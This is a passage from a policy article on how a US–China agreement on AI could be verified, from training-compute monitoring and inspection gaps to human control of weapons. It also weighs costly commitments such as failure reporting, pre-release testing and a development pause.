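The sceptics' strongest argument is that an AI agreement would be hard to verify. During the Cold War, inspectors could count missiles and satellites could photograph launch sites. Software leaves fewer visible signs, and a government cannot tell from outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or serving customers.

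Large training runs are the easiest AI activity to detect, since they need many chips and a lot of electricity. But the 10,000 chips that South Korea plans to buy could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within about four months. If inspectors came every six months, a developer could start such a run after one visit and finish before the next. Continuous monitoring of chips or power use would solve that problem but would reveal far more about a country's AI industry.

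A limit on training compute would also miss improvements made by other means, such as the post-training that made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking. Inspectors would have to test the finished model, preferably without its safeguards, and then make sure the developer was not hiding a stronger one. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other that kind of access soon.

Human control of weapons is even harder to verify. An army can show a foreign visitor a button that a commander must press, but it cannot prove that its software will wait for the commander's approval in wartime. Each side would also gain most from removing that delay during a battle, when nobody could check. Published doctrine, training rules and joint exercises would give some evidence of how an army intends to behave. Without them, the Shenzhen understanding depends on the two sides trusting each other.

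Imperfect verification can still be useful, because a state may keep a promise if it thinks there is a fair chance of being caught breaking it and it values the rest of the agreement. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a narrow definition of a security threat and widening it later, which would limit how much either side has to reveal at first. It also argues that the United States already mostly satisfies CCTV's demand for rules on American companies, citing state investigations of OpenAI, a future audit law in Illinois and a federal framework for testing frontier models. That is too generous, because China asked for public rules and the US government keeps the framework secret, so it cannot reassure China.

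### Promises that would cost something

A promise is better evidence of restraint if keeping it would cost a government money, speed or secrecy. By that test, the texts from New Delhi and APEC ask for very little. The nuclear pledge is important but probably cheap, as neither leader is known to want a machine to decide on a nuclear strike. Several other commitments, some of which the two countries have touched on, would cost much more:

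- **Reporting failures inside laboratories.** Governments would have to require prompt reports from their companies and pass some of them to a rival, even when no foreign network was involved. American developers would reveal more at first because they have the most advanced models.
- **Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors.** China would have to delay or prevent some open releases and lose part of the influence they bring. The United States would have to show that its closed models resist jailbreaks and theft.
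- **Testing before release.** Both countries would have to give testers enough time and delay a model that failed, even if a competitor was about to overtake it.
- **Human approval of individual strikes.** An army would give up some speed, which matters most against an opponent that has not done the same.
- **Publishing research on controlling AI.** The Center for American Progress argues that this gives away no lasting advantage, because everyone is safer when rivals can control their models. Companies may disagree, since a technique that keeps an agent within its instructions also makes it a better product.

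A limit on the speed of development would require the biggest sacrifice. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, arguing that "the Chinese won't pause". Chinese officials have not publicly offered to pause, but Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, said before the May summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".
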